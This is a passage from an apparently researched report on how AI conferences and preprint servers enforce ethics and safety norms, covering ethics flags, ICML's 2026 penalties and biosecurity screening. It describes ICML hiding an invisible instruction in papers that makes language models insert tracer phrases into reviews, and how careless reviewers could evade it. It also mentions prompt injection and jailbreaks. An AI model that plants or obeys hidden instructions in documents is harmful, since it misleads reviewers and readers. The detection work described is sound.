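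The share of papers flagged is a poor measure of how ethical the research is. NeurIPS (2023) reports that the share fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, which its ethics chairs took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. But in 2023 main-track reviewers had to name at least one area of concern when they flagged a paper, which would discourage empty flags. Without the 80 main-track papers flagged in 2022 with no area named, the rate in that track rose from 2.7% to 3.2%.

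### What authors do after a rejection

Most flagged papers are not accepted, and until recently nobody had systematically checked what their authors did next. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced such papers at ICLR, which publishes all submissions and reviews, even for rejected papers.

They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, along with 185,194 reviews, and found 2,498 submissions with an ethics flag. The yearly count rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026, partly because ICLR grew quickly over the same period. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They searched a database of scholarly works for later versions, allowing for new titles and changed author lists, then checked the 601 best matches by hand and kept 446.

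For each of the 446, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They counted a change in the research only if the authors had altered their methods (data, models, evaluations or experimental design) or procedures (such as consent, oversight and release), not if the authors had just added a paragraph about limitations or harms.

| Change after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
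|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| Methods and procedures | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the research itself. In the other 76 cases, they made changes such as adding safety evaluations, obtaining ethical approval, removing identifying information and restricting access to data.

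To find out why, the team read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often replied to ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left the concession out of the next version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. In at least one case, that reviewer gave the paper a 6 while the others gave it a 4 or 5, so addressing the ethical criticism would have done little for the paper's chances of acceptance.

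Three of the 25 researchers the team invited agreed to an interview. One rewrote the introduction and abstract, kept the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared peer review to a "coin flip". Another thought reviews served mostly to filter out papers. The third accepted several criticisms as fair and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation, but cut the contested part of the work and thought the main objection was about presentation.

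The pattern makes sense because reviewers lose their influence over a paper once it is rejected. During the discussion period, a reviewer can still raise the score, and an author can promise a privacy safeguard in one sentence. The next conference's reviewers probably don't know about that promise, and NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to seek out earlier reviews because doing so could reveal who the authors are. The new committee may also miss the problem. If the 14% from the 2021 experiment is a fair guide, an author who ignores the concern has about a six in seven chance of never hearing about it again.

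The compliance model from the first section leads to the same conclusion. With its invented figures of 10 days to comply and 60 days lost to a refusal, an author who does nothing would lose an average of 0.14 × 60, or about 8 days, if every repeated flag led to rejection. Very few repeated flags do, so p is far lower than 0.14 and the 10 days of work are hard to justify on self-interest alone.

### How much the ICLR study proves

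The 83% covers only papers that ICLR didn't publish and that later reappeared in public. It excludes accepted papers, including the conditional acceptances where reviewers have the most influence. It also excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which Nishi and colleagues acknowledge could make ethics review look weaker than it is. They found later versions of only 24% of the rejected and withdrawn papers. Some of the rest may still reappear, since the 2026 submissions make up 44% of all the flagged papers and had less than a year to do so. Authors who resubmit quickly have probably changed their papers less.

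The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, which makes both the 17% and the 83% hard to interpret. Rejected papers change between conferences for many reasons, and some of the 76 teams might have added a safety evaluation anyway. It would also help to know how often authors act on technical criticism after a rejection. If they run only a fifth of the experiments that reviewers ask for, then they act on ethical concerns about as often as on technical ones, and the problem lies with peer review in general.

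Some flags were surely wrong, too. If a reviewer wrongly accuses an author of skipping ethical approval, the author needs to add a sentence saying that the approval exists, which the study would class as mainly wording. An author whose paper had no ethical problem doesn't need to change anything. In six of the 25 review histories, the practice at issue was already in place. The team chose the 25 for variety, so this isn't an error rate, but together with the 103 mistaken flags at NeurIPS 2022 it suggests that a fair number of the 370 unchanged projects didn't need to change. Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to calibrate their labels, but they don't report how often they agreed.

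The study is therefore good evidence that a flag followed by a rejection seldom constrains anyone. It is much weaker evidence of how often authors ignore a valid concern, and it can't show how ethics review affects the papers that conferences accept.

### Three proposed remedies

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that flags should follow a paper to its next conference. Authors would confidentially disclose the category of an earlier flag and state whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern afresh. The new reviewers would not receive the earlier review or its scores.

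The secrecy is meant to protect resubmitted papers from bias. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 papers and were biased against those they knew a similar conference had rejected. A mistaken flag would do more harm if it stayed with a paper than if it disappeared. The proposal would also need many more ethics reviewers. About three quarters of flagged ICLR papers are rejected or withdrawn, which at the 2026 level means roughly 800 a year. If all of them were resubmitted and each ethics reviewer took five, 160 reviewers would be needed. In 2022, NeurIPS invited 328 ethics reviewers and 128 agreed.

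ACL Rolling Review already does something similar for reviews of every kind. Authors who resubmit must link to the earlier version and respond to each criticism by describing a revision or explaining why they disagree. The organisers can desk-reject a paper that hides its history or ignores relevant feedback. New reviewers see the old reviews only after writing their own, which limits bias. But this works because many language-processing conferences draw on one pool of reviews. Authors who would rather not answer a criticism can take the paper to NeurIPS, where they won't have to answer it. Without agreement among the large conferences, carrying flags forward would mostly encourage authors to switch between them.

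Another weakness of conference review is that it comes late. Prunkl and colleagues note that conferences see a project when the work is done, while funders and the institutional boards that approve research on people intervene near the start. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) argues for a separate institutional review for the same reason, beginning before researchers have fixed their data and models. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require an ethics pre-submission before the full paper. This would catch problems while they are easy to fix, but conferences would have to examine thousands of plans for papers that are never finished, and many authors don't know a year ahead where they will submit. Limiting the requirement to projects that involve human participants or obviously hazardous capabilities would be more practical, although someone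 would have to decide which projects those are.

The third remedy is to match ethics reviewers more closely to the paper's field. At NeurIPS in 2021, 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination and fairness, and 34 papers were flagged in that area. Thirteen had legal expertise, and 28 papers were flagged for legal issues. The list had no separate area for weapons or biological hazards. Authors would probably take criticism more seriously from someone who understood the work, judging by the third interviewee's complaint about narrowly focused computer scientists. But the experts best placed to judge a hazardous method often work on similar methods and may be used to risks that would alarm an outsider.

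### Whether reviewers should judge social harm at all

In December 2020 Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, publicly objected to NeurIPS rejecting papers after ethics review. GeekWire reported that he asked, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" The blog Computational Complexity raised a related but milder concern. It accepted that the four rejections that year might have had good grounds, such as breaches of professional ethics, but said that outsiders couldn't see the criteria and that a conference can slide into rejecting papers because it dislikes their questions or results.

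A conference is entitled to decide what it publishes, and since 2023 NeurIPS has had a written code that authors can read beforehand. This answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help much when researchers disagree about the norm itself. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM received a paper that measured internet censorship through the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After long debates, the committee published it with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Prunkl and colleagues take the case as a sign that oversight by a research community works less well when the community hasn't settled its norms.

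Values also differ between countries. ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations* tells ethics reviewers to apply the association's shared code rather than their own national laws. In one of its examples of a bad review, the reviewer faults authors for paying annotators less than the British minimum wage. The reviewer would do better to ask whether they paid a local living wage.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer, because most of what reviewers know about a project comes from its authors. A security researcher interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) thought reviewers could judge whether a write-up addressed ethical issues, but not whether the researchers had behaved ethically. Social harm is even harder to predict. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) acknowledges that real-world effects often come from many papers together,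 which makes them difficult to attribute to any single one.

These objections have less force against narrow rules about conduct. A reviewer doesn't need a theory of social harm to ask whether authors used a withdrawn dataset or warned a system's owner before publishing an attack on it. NeurIPS ethics reviewers found both problems in 2021. Conferences could enforce rules like these strictly and keep ethics review advisory for papers whose harm depends on what other people later do with the method. Some of the most hazardous papers would still get only advice, because a method can be dangerous even when its authors have followed every rule of conduct.

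## What conferences can penalise and whom they cannot reach

Ethics review seldom leads to a paper's rejection, but conferences can impose severe penalties when someone breaks a rule they care about. In 2026 ICML desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, because reviewers connected with those papers had used a language model after agreeing not to.

### The ICML rejections

Machine learning researchers disagree about whether reviewers should use language models, so ICML offered two policies for its 2026 meeting. Policy A banned them, except for inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use one to help them understand a paper or polish their prose, but not to assess the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers, and reviewers declared which policy they preferred. ICML then assigned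 each reviewer a policy and warned that it might reject the submissions of anyone who broke it.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers looked for offenders. They compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. There were more than 14 billion possible pairs, so a person would almost never write the right two by chance. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001. Someone also checked every flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had only pointed out the hidden text.

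ICML found 795 reviews that broke its rules on language model use, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people. It deleted these reviews and removed from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had used a language model for more than half of their reviews. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, whom authors nominate in return for having their own paper considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers whose authors had nominated them. These rejections also penalised co-authors who had kept every rule, while the other 108 reviewers lost no paper because they weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

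ICML could penalise reviewers because they had agreed to an explicit rule, a breach left evidence in the review, and the conference needed nobody's help to impose the penalty. The agreement was unusually clear, since ICML assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or had said that either policy was fine. The organisers also chose to judge only whether a reviewer had used a language model, not the quality of the review or the reviewer's intentions.

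The method catches only careless reviewers, because others could remove the hidden text or rewrite the output, and the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The models also didn't always follow the hidden instruction, although most did so more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests. The real number of offenders is probably higher than 506, but nobody knows by how much.

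The rejections also don't show that the penalty deterred anyone. In the compliance model, with the invented loss of 60 days, a one-in-four chance of acceptance, and p = 0.8 for a reviewer who pastes in the output unchanged, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 60 = 12 days. That is far more time than most people need to write a review. Hundreds of reviewers took the risk anyway, most likely because they didn't expect ICML to check. People act on their own estimate of p, and a conference may have to punish some of them before the rest revise theirs. Comparable figures from ICML's 2027 meeting would be better evidence of whether the penalty deters reviewers.

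NeurIPS imposed a similar penalty on weaker evidence. NeurIPS (2026) required authors in its 2026 position paper track, which is for arguments rather than new results, to write their papers substantially themselves and attest that they had. The chairs ran the 969 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and gave authors until 15 June to prove that another 123 followed the rule. A detector's score is an estimate, whereas ICML's hidden phrases come close to proof. The chairs cited audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1% and chose strict thresholds, but their own test of different ways of using AI covered passages from only ten papers. They rejected 77 submissions on the score alone, with no ordinary right of appeal.

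Conferences may be able to enforce safety practices that reviewers can't observe by requiring records of them. In the 123 borderline cases, authors had to supply a version history showing that the substance of the paper existed before any AI edits. A conference could similarly demand dated records showing that a team tested its model for misuse before releasing it, and reject the paper if the team has none.

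### Safety norms that could carry such a penalty

So far, conferences have used their heaviest penalties mainly to protect reviewing. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lists grounds for rejecting all of an author's papers, including colluding, neglecting reviewing duties, failing to cite one's own related submissions, and prompt injection (hiding text in a paper to manipulate language models). None of the listed grounds concerns harm to the public. ICML also records the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences or journals that ask, so a penalty can outlast a single paper, as arXiv's suspensions of authors do.

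A safety norm that requires authors to publish evaluation results could work in the same way. For example, a conference could require any paper releasing model weights to include the results of a named set of misuse tests. Authors would accept the condition when they submit, a script could find the papers without results, and the organisers could reject those papers the same day. As with the NeurIPS checklist, authors would only have to supply something, and a team could run the tests badly. But a reviewer could rerun a named test on the released model, which nobody can do with a paragraph about societal impact. Invented results would count as fraud, which ICML already forbids.

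Organisers could also check compliance with several norms in the NeurIPS code of ethics. NeurIPS keeps a list of datasets withdrawn by their creators, so a program could search every submission for the names on it. If authors promise gated weights, a volunteer can try the download link to check that access is restricted. Authors who attack a commercial system could attach the dated email in which they warned its owner. Organisers would have to repeat some of these checks when the final version is submitted, because many teams release their models only after acceptance.

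Poor foresight is different because organisers may disagree about it in good faith, as the paired NeurIPS committees did over most flags in 2021. If a flag alone had carried ICML's penalty, whether an author was penalised would often have depended on which committee reviewed the paper.

Mass enforcement also needs a very low error rate. If a language model judged the risk discussions in all 21,575 papers that NeurIPS received in 2025 and wrongly failed 1% of them, about 216 adequate papers would be falsely accused. Organisers could have people check every failure, but reading and judging each discussion takes much longer than looking for two odd phrases.

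### The NeurIPS sanctions dispute

In March 2026 NeurIPS announced a rule that it had the formal power to enforce, and withdrew most of it within four days.

NeurIPS published its conference handbook on 23 March. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the foundation behind NeurIPS said it couldn't provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing organisations under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a search tool run by the US Treasury's sanctions office, but The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that the tool covers more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. Baptista reported for Reuters that NeurIPS had previously barred only organisations on the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which the US often uses against militants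 and drug traffickers. The search tool also covered dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China.

On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, called on Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for and submitting papers to NeurIPS. Zhan (2026), in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!*, reports that the federation also threatened to remove NeurIPS from its list of recommended conferences. Chinese universities use the federation's rankings in promotion decisions, so the threat endangered careers as well as the conference's reputation. The protest also spread beyond China. On 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, announced that she would not review for NeurIPS that year.

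On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), an influential national body, stopped accepting applications for funding to attend the meeting. CAST also said in its *Statement* (2026) that applicants for its project funding could no longer present NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements. Later that day NeurIPS apologised, blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and replaced the link (NeurIPS, 2026). Under the narrower rule, set out in *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS refuses submissions from organisations on the SDN list and people affiliated with them, but considers those from organisations on the other sanctions lists. The new text still wrongly places the sanctions office in the State Department rather than the Treasury.

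The Wire China found in April that, despite the apology, CAST still refused to count NeurIPS 2026 papers. A Chinese scientist who had overseen reviewers as an area chair said many peers had decided not to submit because doing so might look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers.

It's hard to say how much the boycott mattered. NeurIPS maintains that it never meant to go beyond the law, and linking to the wrong list is an easy mistake. The protests probably explain why it corrected the mistake in four days. But NeurIPS changed only the part of the rule that the law didn't require, and kept the ban on SDN organisations.

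The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large publisher of engineering research, faced a very similar situation in 2019. The United States had restricted trade with Huawei, and on 29 May IEEE confirmed that it had barred the company's employees from peer review. Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* reports that IEEE cited US rules barring them from activities not generally open to the public. The next day the China Computer Federation said it would suspend cooperation with IEEE's publications division, according to siliconindia's *Science publisher IEEE lifts ban on Huawei reviewers*. IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees to peer review process* reports that the US government had clarified that its export controls did not apply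 to IEEE's publishing. This reversal also took four days, but in this case the government's clarification gave IEEE a legal reason to lift the restriction.

### Why authors and reviewers have power over a venue

Conferences can't run without volunteers, many of whom are also authors. In 2025, NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers and 1,985 area chairs (NeurIPS, 2025). If one reviewer in ten had refused to serve, the organisers would have had to replace about 2,200 people or give the other reviewers more papers. Chinese researchers matter especially, because China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS that year, according to an analysis that The Wire China cites.

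CAST decided that a NeurIPS paper would count for less, which made publishing there less valuable to Chinese authors. According to The Wire China's source, it has also talked to the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about becoming more competitive. If they succeed, authors will have a better alternative to NeurIPS. In the compliance model, both changes reduce L, the loss from a refusal, and so weaken any rule NeurIPS wants to enforce, including a safety rule.

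National bodies may have limited influence over where authors submit papers. The China Computer Federation downgraded IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, from its A class to its B class. Yet Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that Chinese authors sent the 2026 meeting more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of all submissions, and concludes that people may overestimate the effect of the rankings. The article gives no Chinese total for earlier years, so submissions from China may still have fallen. Authors may also find a lower ranking easier to ignore than a call to boycott.

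A safety rule would be less likely than the sanctions rule to provoke a boycott. NeurIPS had excluded people because of who employed them, so a researcher at a listed company could comply only by changing jobs. A rule on misuse tests would apply to everyone and require work that most teams could do. The burden would also fall on thousands of separate authors, who might complain but have no single organisation to coordinate a refusal.

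NeurIPS could defend its remaining ban by pointing to US law, but it would have to defend a voluntary safety rule on its merits and could drop that rule at any time. Some safety rules would also seem aimed at particular countries. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models with open weights, so a conference that penalised open release might face the same accusation of acting politically, however good its reasons. Organisers could reduce that risk by consulting authors in several countries before adopting a rule. ICML surveyed its community twice before settling on its two reviewing policies, while many Chinese researchers seem to have learned of the sanctions rule from a link in a handbook.

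### Developers who bypass peer review

A conference can punish only people who want something from it. Large AI companies still publish a good deal of research at conferences. According to an analysis cited by The Wire China, Google was the largest contributor to NeurIPS until Tsinghua University overtook it in 2025. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also help organise the 2026 meeting. But a company can publish hundreds of papers at conferences and still release its most capable models without submitting anything about them.

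OpenAI's GPT-3 paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2020 with the longest impact statement of that year. In 2023, OpenAI published the GPT-4 technical report itself and, citing competition and safety, gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method. NeurIPS could have asked for more detail only if OpenAI had submitted the report to the conference.

Companies also decide which papers their employees can submit to conferences. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal vetting and was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. Such vetting can keep hazardous methods private, but it can also hide research that makes a company's products look unsafe, and conferences cannot tell which papers have been withheld.

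Conferences are also slow, which gives developers another reason to avoid them. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI results often stay current for less than seven months, so many are out of date before they are presented. A paper submitted to NeurIPS by the deadline in May 2026 reaches the main meeting in Sydney about seven months later. A company that releases models several times a year would be presenting an old one. Rejection may not matter much either. Chen and colleagues mention Mamba, a neural network design that many researchers adopted even though a conference had rejected it.

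In October 2026 OpenAI showed how much research a company can publish without a conference. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that the company had posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The NeurIPS main track accepted about seven times as many papers in 2025. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

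Proof-checking software can do much of what referees do for those papers, and do it faster. Peer review is therefore less necessary for establishing that a result is correct, which has been one of the main reasons to submit to a conference. No comparable software can establish that a developer has assessed a model's dangers properly. OpenAI also kept the model that wrote the manuscripts inside the company, so a conference would have had little influence over its safety even if OpenAI had submitted all 722 papers.

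Conferences do have some influence over the people who work at these companies. Many want publications for their careers, and a conference can penalise them individually, as ICML did. It can require them to document the experiments in their own paper, but probably not to publish safety tests for a product the paper doesn't mention. Outside researchers are easier to reach. A doctoral student who finds a way to break a commercial chatbot has to follow NeurIPS's disclosure rules to get the paper accepted, while the company can launch the chatbot without following any of the conference's rules.

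Conferences could use sponsorship to try to reach even companies that never submit a paper. NeurIPS sells sponsorships and exhibition space, which companies use to meet potential recruits. The conference could offer these only to developers that publish evaluation results for their released models, and checking whether those results exist would take an afternoon. But it would risk losing some of the money that pays for the meeting, and a company that didn't want to comply could recruit elsewhere.

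## Screening at preprint servers

Many researchers who skip peer review still post their work on a preprint server, and in AI a preprint can be all they need. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, said in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv is arguably displacing journals and conferences in computer science, where a complete paper on the server can itself confer status. arXiv therefore reaches people whom conferences can't, and they lose something if it refuses their work. Whether it could use that position to enforce a safety norm depends mostly on what its moderators look for before they post a paper.

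### What arXiv's moderators check

arXiv's volunteer moderators hold the highest degree in their field, and arXiv's staff and advisory committees approve their appointment. They screen each paper before arXiv announces it, and can decline it or move it to another subject category.

arXiv's published grounds for declining a paper include careless preparation, unprofessional language, lack of originality, plagiarism, falsified content and a subject that the server doesn't cover. It may also decline coursework, research proposals and news. There is even guidance on offensive images, which mentions "Lena", a picture cropped from a magazine nude. But none of the grounds concerns hazardous research. A paper on making a virus spread more easily, or on stripping the safeguards from a language model, could be original, careful and on topic, and so pass on every count.

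*Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) compares the policies of three preprint servers and notes this gap, which it suggests might matter because arXiv accepts quantitative biology. arXiv could refuse a hazardous paper without a new rule, since its list of grounds is not exhaustive and it reserves the right to decline or remove anything. But without a written guideline, moderators are unlikely to search for such hazards, and authors have no norm to follow.

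Authors can appeal, though arXiv sometimes requires them to get the paper into a conventional journal first. The decision on appeal is final and comes without feedback. Section chairs review whether moderators followed the procedure but seldom overrule the moderators' judgement of a paper's content. This procedure is tolerable when the dispute is over whether a paper is original enough. If arXiv refused papers as hazardous under the same procedure, an author could lose an appeal without learning what the supposed danger was.

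arXiv keeps announced papers on the permanent record and considers a request for removal only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence. According to *Monthly Submissions*, arXiv's running count, it had received 2,980,812 papers by 12 March 2026 and deleted 156, or about one in 19,000. If moderators miss a hazardous method before the paper is announced, arXiv has little chance of recalling it.

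### Stricter rules in 2025 and 2026

arXiv has become much stricter since late 2025, but about quality rather than hazards. The requirement of peer review for review and position papers in computer science came first, and Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, lists the steps that followed. In January 2026 arXiv started requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where previously an academic email address had been enough. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. The October cap limits each author to two new submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time.

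Boboris described the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Avasthi (2026), a longtime advocate of preprints, objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. She notes that even rejected submissions count towards an author's limit of two. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, defended the cap, saying that a few authors were submitting many poor papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. Both sides agree that moderators are short of time, and checking submissions for hazards would also take up their time.

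The ban is arXiv's heaviest penalty, and it applies only where there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors didn't check what a model wrote. Dietterich's examples were references to papers that don't exist, chatbot remarks left in the text, and a table with a note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The Next Web reports that a section chair has to confirm the moderators' finding and that authors can appeal. CERN Courier (2026) adds that arXiv runs a detection algorithm and that readers can report papers it misses. Co-authors normally share responsibility, unless someone listed them without their consent. After the ban, authors who have to pass peer review elsewhere typically need three peer-reviewed papers before arXiv lifts all restrictions.

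Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. He cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to preprint servers in 2025. The study estimates that thousands of papers containing such references will reach arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, he argues, authors will have little reason to check their references.

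Under the compliance model, a few bans might be enough, because checking references takes far less time than an author would lose to a ban. Suppose, as another invented example, that checking takes half a day and a ban sets an author back the equivalent of 100 days. The break-even probability is 0.5/100, or one in 200. If only one offending paper in 100 led arXiv to ban its authors, the expected loss would be one day, twice the time checking takes. Authors would still have to believe the risk was that high, and many of ICML's reviewers evidently didn't.

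### Why a hazard is harder to prove

A moderator can check whether a reference exists without special knowledge of the field, and a wrongly accused author can settle the matter by producing the cited paper. arXiv also doesn't have to decide whether a language model wrote the text, which detection software can't reliably establish for well-edited prose. The rule rarely requires a difficult judgement, but it misses fluent papers with fabricated results, as The Next Web points out.

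Whether a method is hazardous depends on facts outside the paper, such as what is already public, how much skill the method takes and whether defenders can use it first. Experts can read the same abstract and disagree about all of these. Looking for careless work wouldn't help screeners find hazardous papers, since a method is usually dangerous because it works. Appeals would also be awkward, because arXiv might have to defend a refusal by explaining how someone could misuse the paper.

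Banning authors after their paper is announced does less good if the paper contains a dangerous protocol than if it contains invented references. The ban may deter others in both cases, but people who have already downloaded the protocol will still have it.

As at conferences, a safety rule would be easier to enforce if it required something visible in the submission, such as a link to a model card. But with more than 40,000 submissions a month, if one in 200 were flagged by mistake, staff would have about 200 more cases to sort out each month.

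### How bioRxiv and medRxiv screen for harm

Biology and medicine have preprint servers that screen papers for potential harm to the public. bioRxiv opened in 2013 for biology and medRxiv in 2019 for health research, and a nonprofit called openRxiv has run both since 2025. bioRxiv (2022) describes two stages of screening. Staff first check the article type, look for information that identifies patients and use software to check for plagiarism. Volunteers who lead their own research groups then consider whether the manuscript is biological research and whether posting it could harm the public. If they have concerns, they refer it to staff, who can consult the founders and outside advisers. The process usually takes one or two days.

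medRxiv's volunteer screeners are clinicians and other health professionals, and screening takes two to four days (medRxiv, 2022). The server screens for material that could endanger patients or the public, which it says may include "studies describing dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. It accepts manuscripts only in English because it can't screen for dangerous content in other languages.

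Both servers can decline a manuscript as "better after peer review", which implies no wrongdoing. In *The Story behind the Science*, the servers' co-founder Sever (2026) recalls telling a US biosecurity advisory board that dual-use research of concern would fall into this category. The COVID-19 pandemic made the category harder to apply, because researchers had to decide what counted as a potential pandemic pathogen when one was already causing a pandemic. Three outside scientists agreed to advise on doubtful papers. Sever reports that "in the end, there were few issues", but gives no number.

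About 5% of bioRxiv submissions don't meet its criteria, which is the only published figure on refusals. It includes reviews, protocols and papers on the wrong subject, so it doesn't show how often bioRxiv refuses work as hazardous. Smith and Sandbrink found no public explanation of what bioRxiv considers a biosecurity risk, and they inferred a fairly permissive standard from the papers on engineering viruses that they found on the server. Daniel Greene, a biosecurity researcher, has also criticised bioRxiv for sharing too little about its practices. Without a published standard or a count of papers refused as hazardous, outsiders can't tell how carefully bioRxiv screens for hazards.

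Papers are no easier to recall from these servers than from arXiv. When authors withdraw a medRxiv preprint, the original stays accessible with a watermark, and medRxiv has removed papers outright only in extremely rare cases, for legal or safety reasons. Early in the pandemic, a bioRxiv preprint suggested significant molecular similarities between the new coronavirus and HIV. *Publication rate and citation counts for preprints released during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the preprint had already fed conspiracy theories by the time it was withdrawn. The preprint was dangerous because it was wrong, and critics could at least explain that in public. Correct instructions for making something dangerous would be worse, because no rebuttal could make them less useful.

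### A search for dual-use research on bioRxiv

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many bioRxiv preprints a stricter screen would catch in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*. They collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts for dangerous pathogens and toxins, technical protocols and policy terms, drawing on US policy and an international export control list. This word filter kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

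They then took the 1,000 most recent of these and had a language model, GPT-4.1, score each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered kinds of dual-use research, such as making a pathogen more virulent or helping it resist treatment. Three covered pathogens with pandemic potential, and five covered how much risky technical detail the abstract gave. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the team flagged papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion. They flagged 232 papers (23.2%), of which 114 met the threshold on a dual-use criterion, 142 on a pandemic criterion and 53 on technical detail. Only 13 met it in all three groups.

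If the other filtered papers were flagged at the same rate, about 548 (0.232 × 2,361) would be flagged over the two years, or roughly five a week for people to review. If each review took two hours, an invented figure, one expert would need less than a day and a half a week. bioRxiv posts about 500 submissions a week and, if its 5% refusal rate from 2022 still holds, already turns away around 27, so the extra work looks manageable.

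The estimate of five a week is less certain than it looks. The 1,000 papers were the most recent rather than a random sample, so a busy season for one virus could distort the rate. The estimate also relies on titles and abstracts, which leave out the methods sections and supplementary files where the most usable details are likely to be. A full-text search might find more hazards, or show that some alarming abstracts describe work that nobody could reproduce.

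Nobody has checked on a large scale whether biosecurity experts would agree with the flags. Many probably wouldn't, because one criterion is met by any research involving a pathogen that could spread widely among people. A harmless vaccine study on the coronavirus could be flagged for its subject alone. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the flagged preprints make information related to dual-use research openly available, not that the preprints are dangerous.

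The model's answers also sometimes varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured agreement between the three runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The usual standard is 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.67 for tentative ones. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and eight reached 0.67, one of them only after rounding. The lowest alpha was 0.33, for the criterion on routes to making or acquiring a dangerous agent.

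Changing the model made an even bigger difference. On the filtered papers, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 1.16 across all criteria, while the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave 0.19. A server that used gpt-oss-120b with the same threshold would presumably get far fewer than five flags a week. Newer models may be more consistent, but a server would still need expert judgements to find out which model's scores were right.

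When the team scored 500 random bioRxiv papers that the word filter had discarded, the average was only 0.02, so the filter probably missed few abstracts that the model would have flagged. But it depended on official lists of dangerous agents, and no equivalent lists exist for AI. A search for "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, would find papers on defence as well as attack. If arXiv had to examine about 1% of submissions, the same share as in the bioRxiv estimate, its September 2026 total would mean checking some 420 papers that month, or nearly 100 a week.

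Sharma and colleagues suggest that AI developers could use the flags to keep hazardous biology out of training data, even if the flagged papers stay public. They cite research in which such filtering made models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, although the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

### Sharing flags between servers

A server's refusal has little effect if another server posts the paper the next day, and the author's loss L in the compliance model is then close to zero. Smith and Sandbrink knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv had declined over public health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv.

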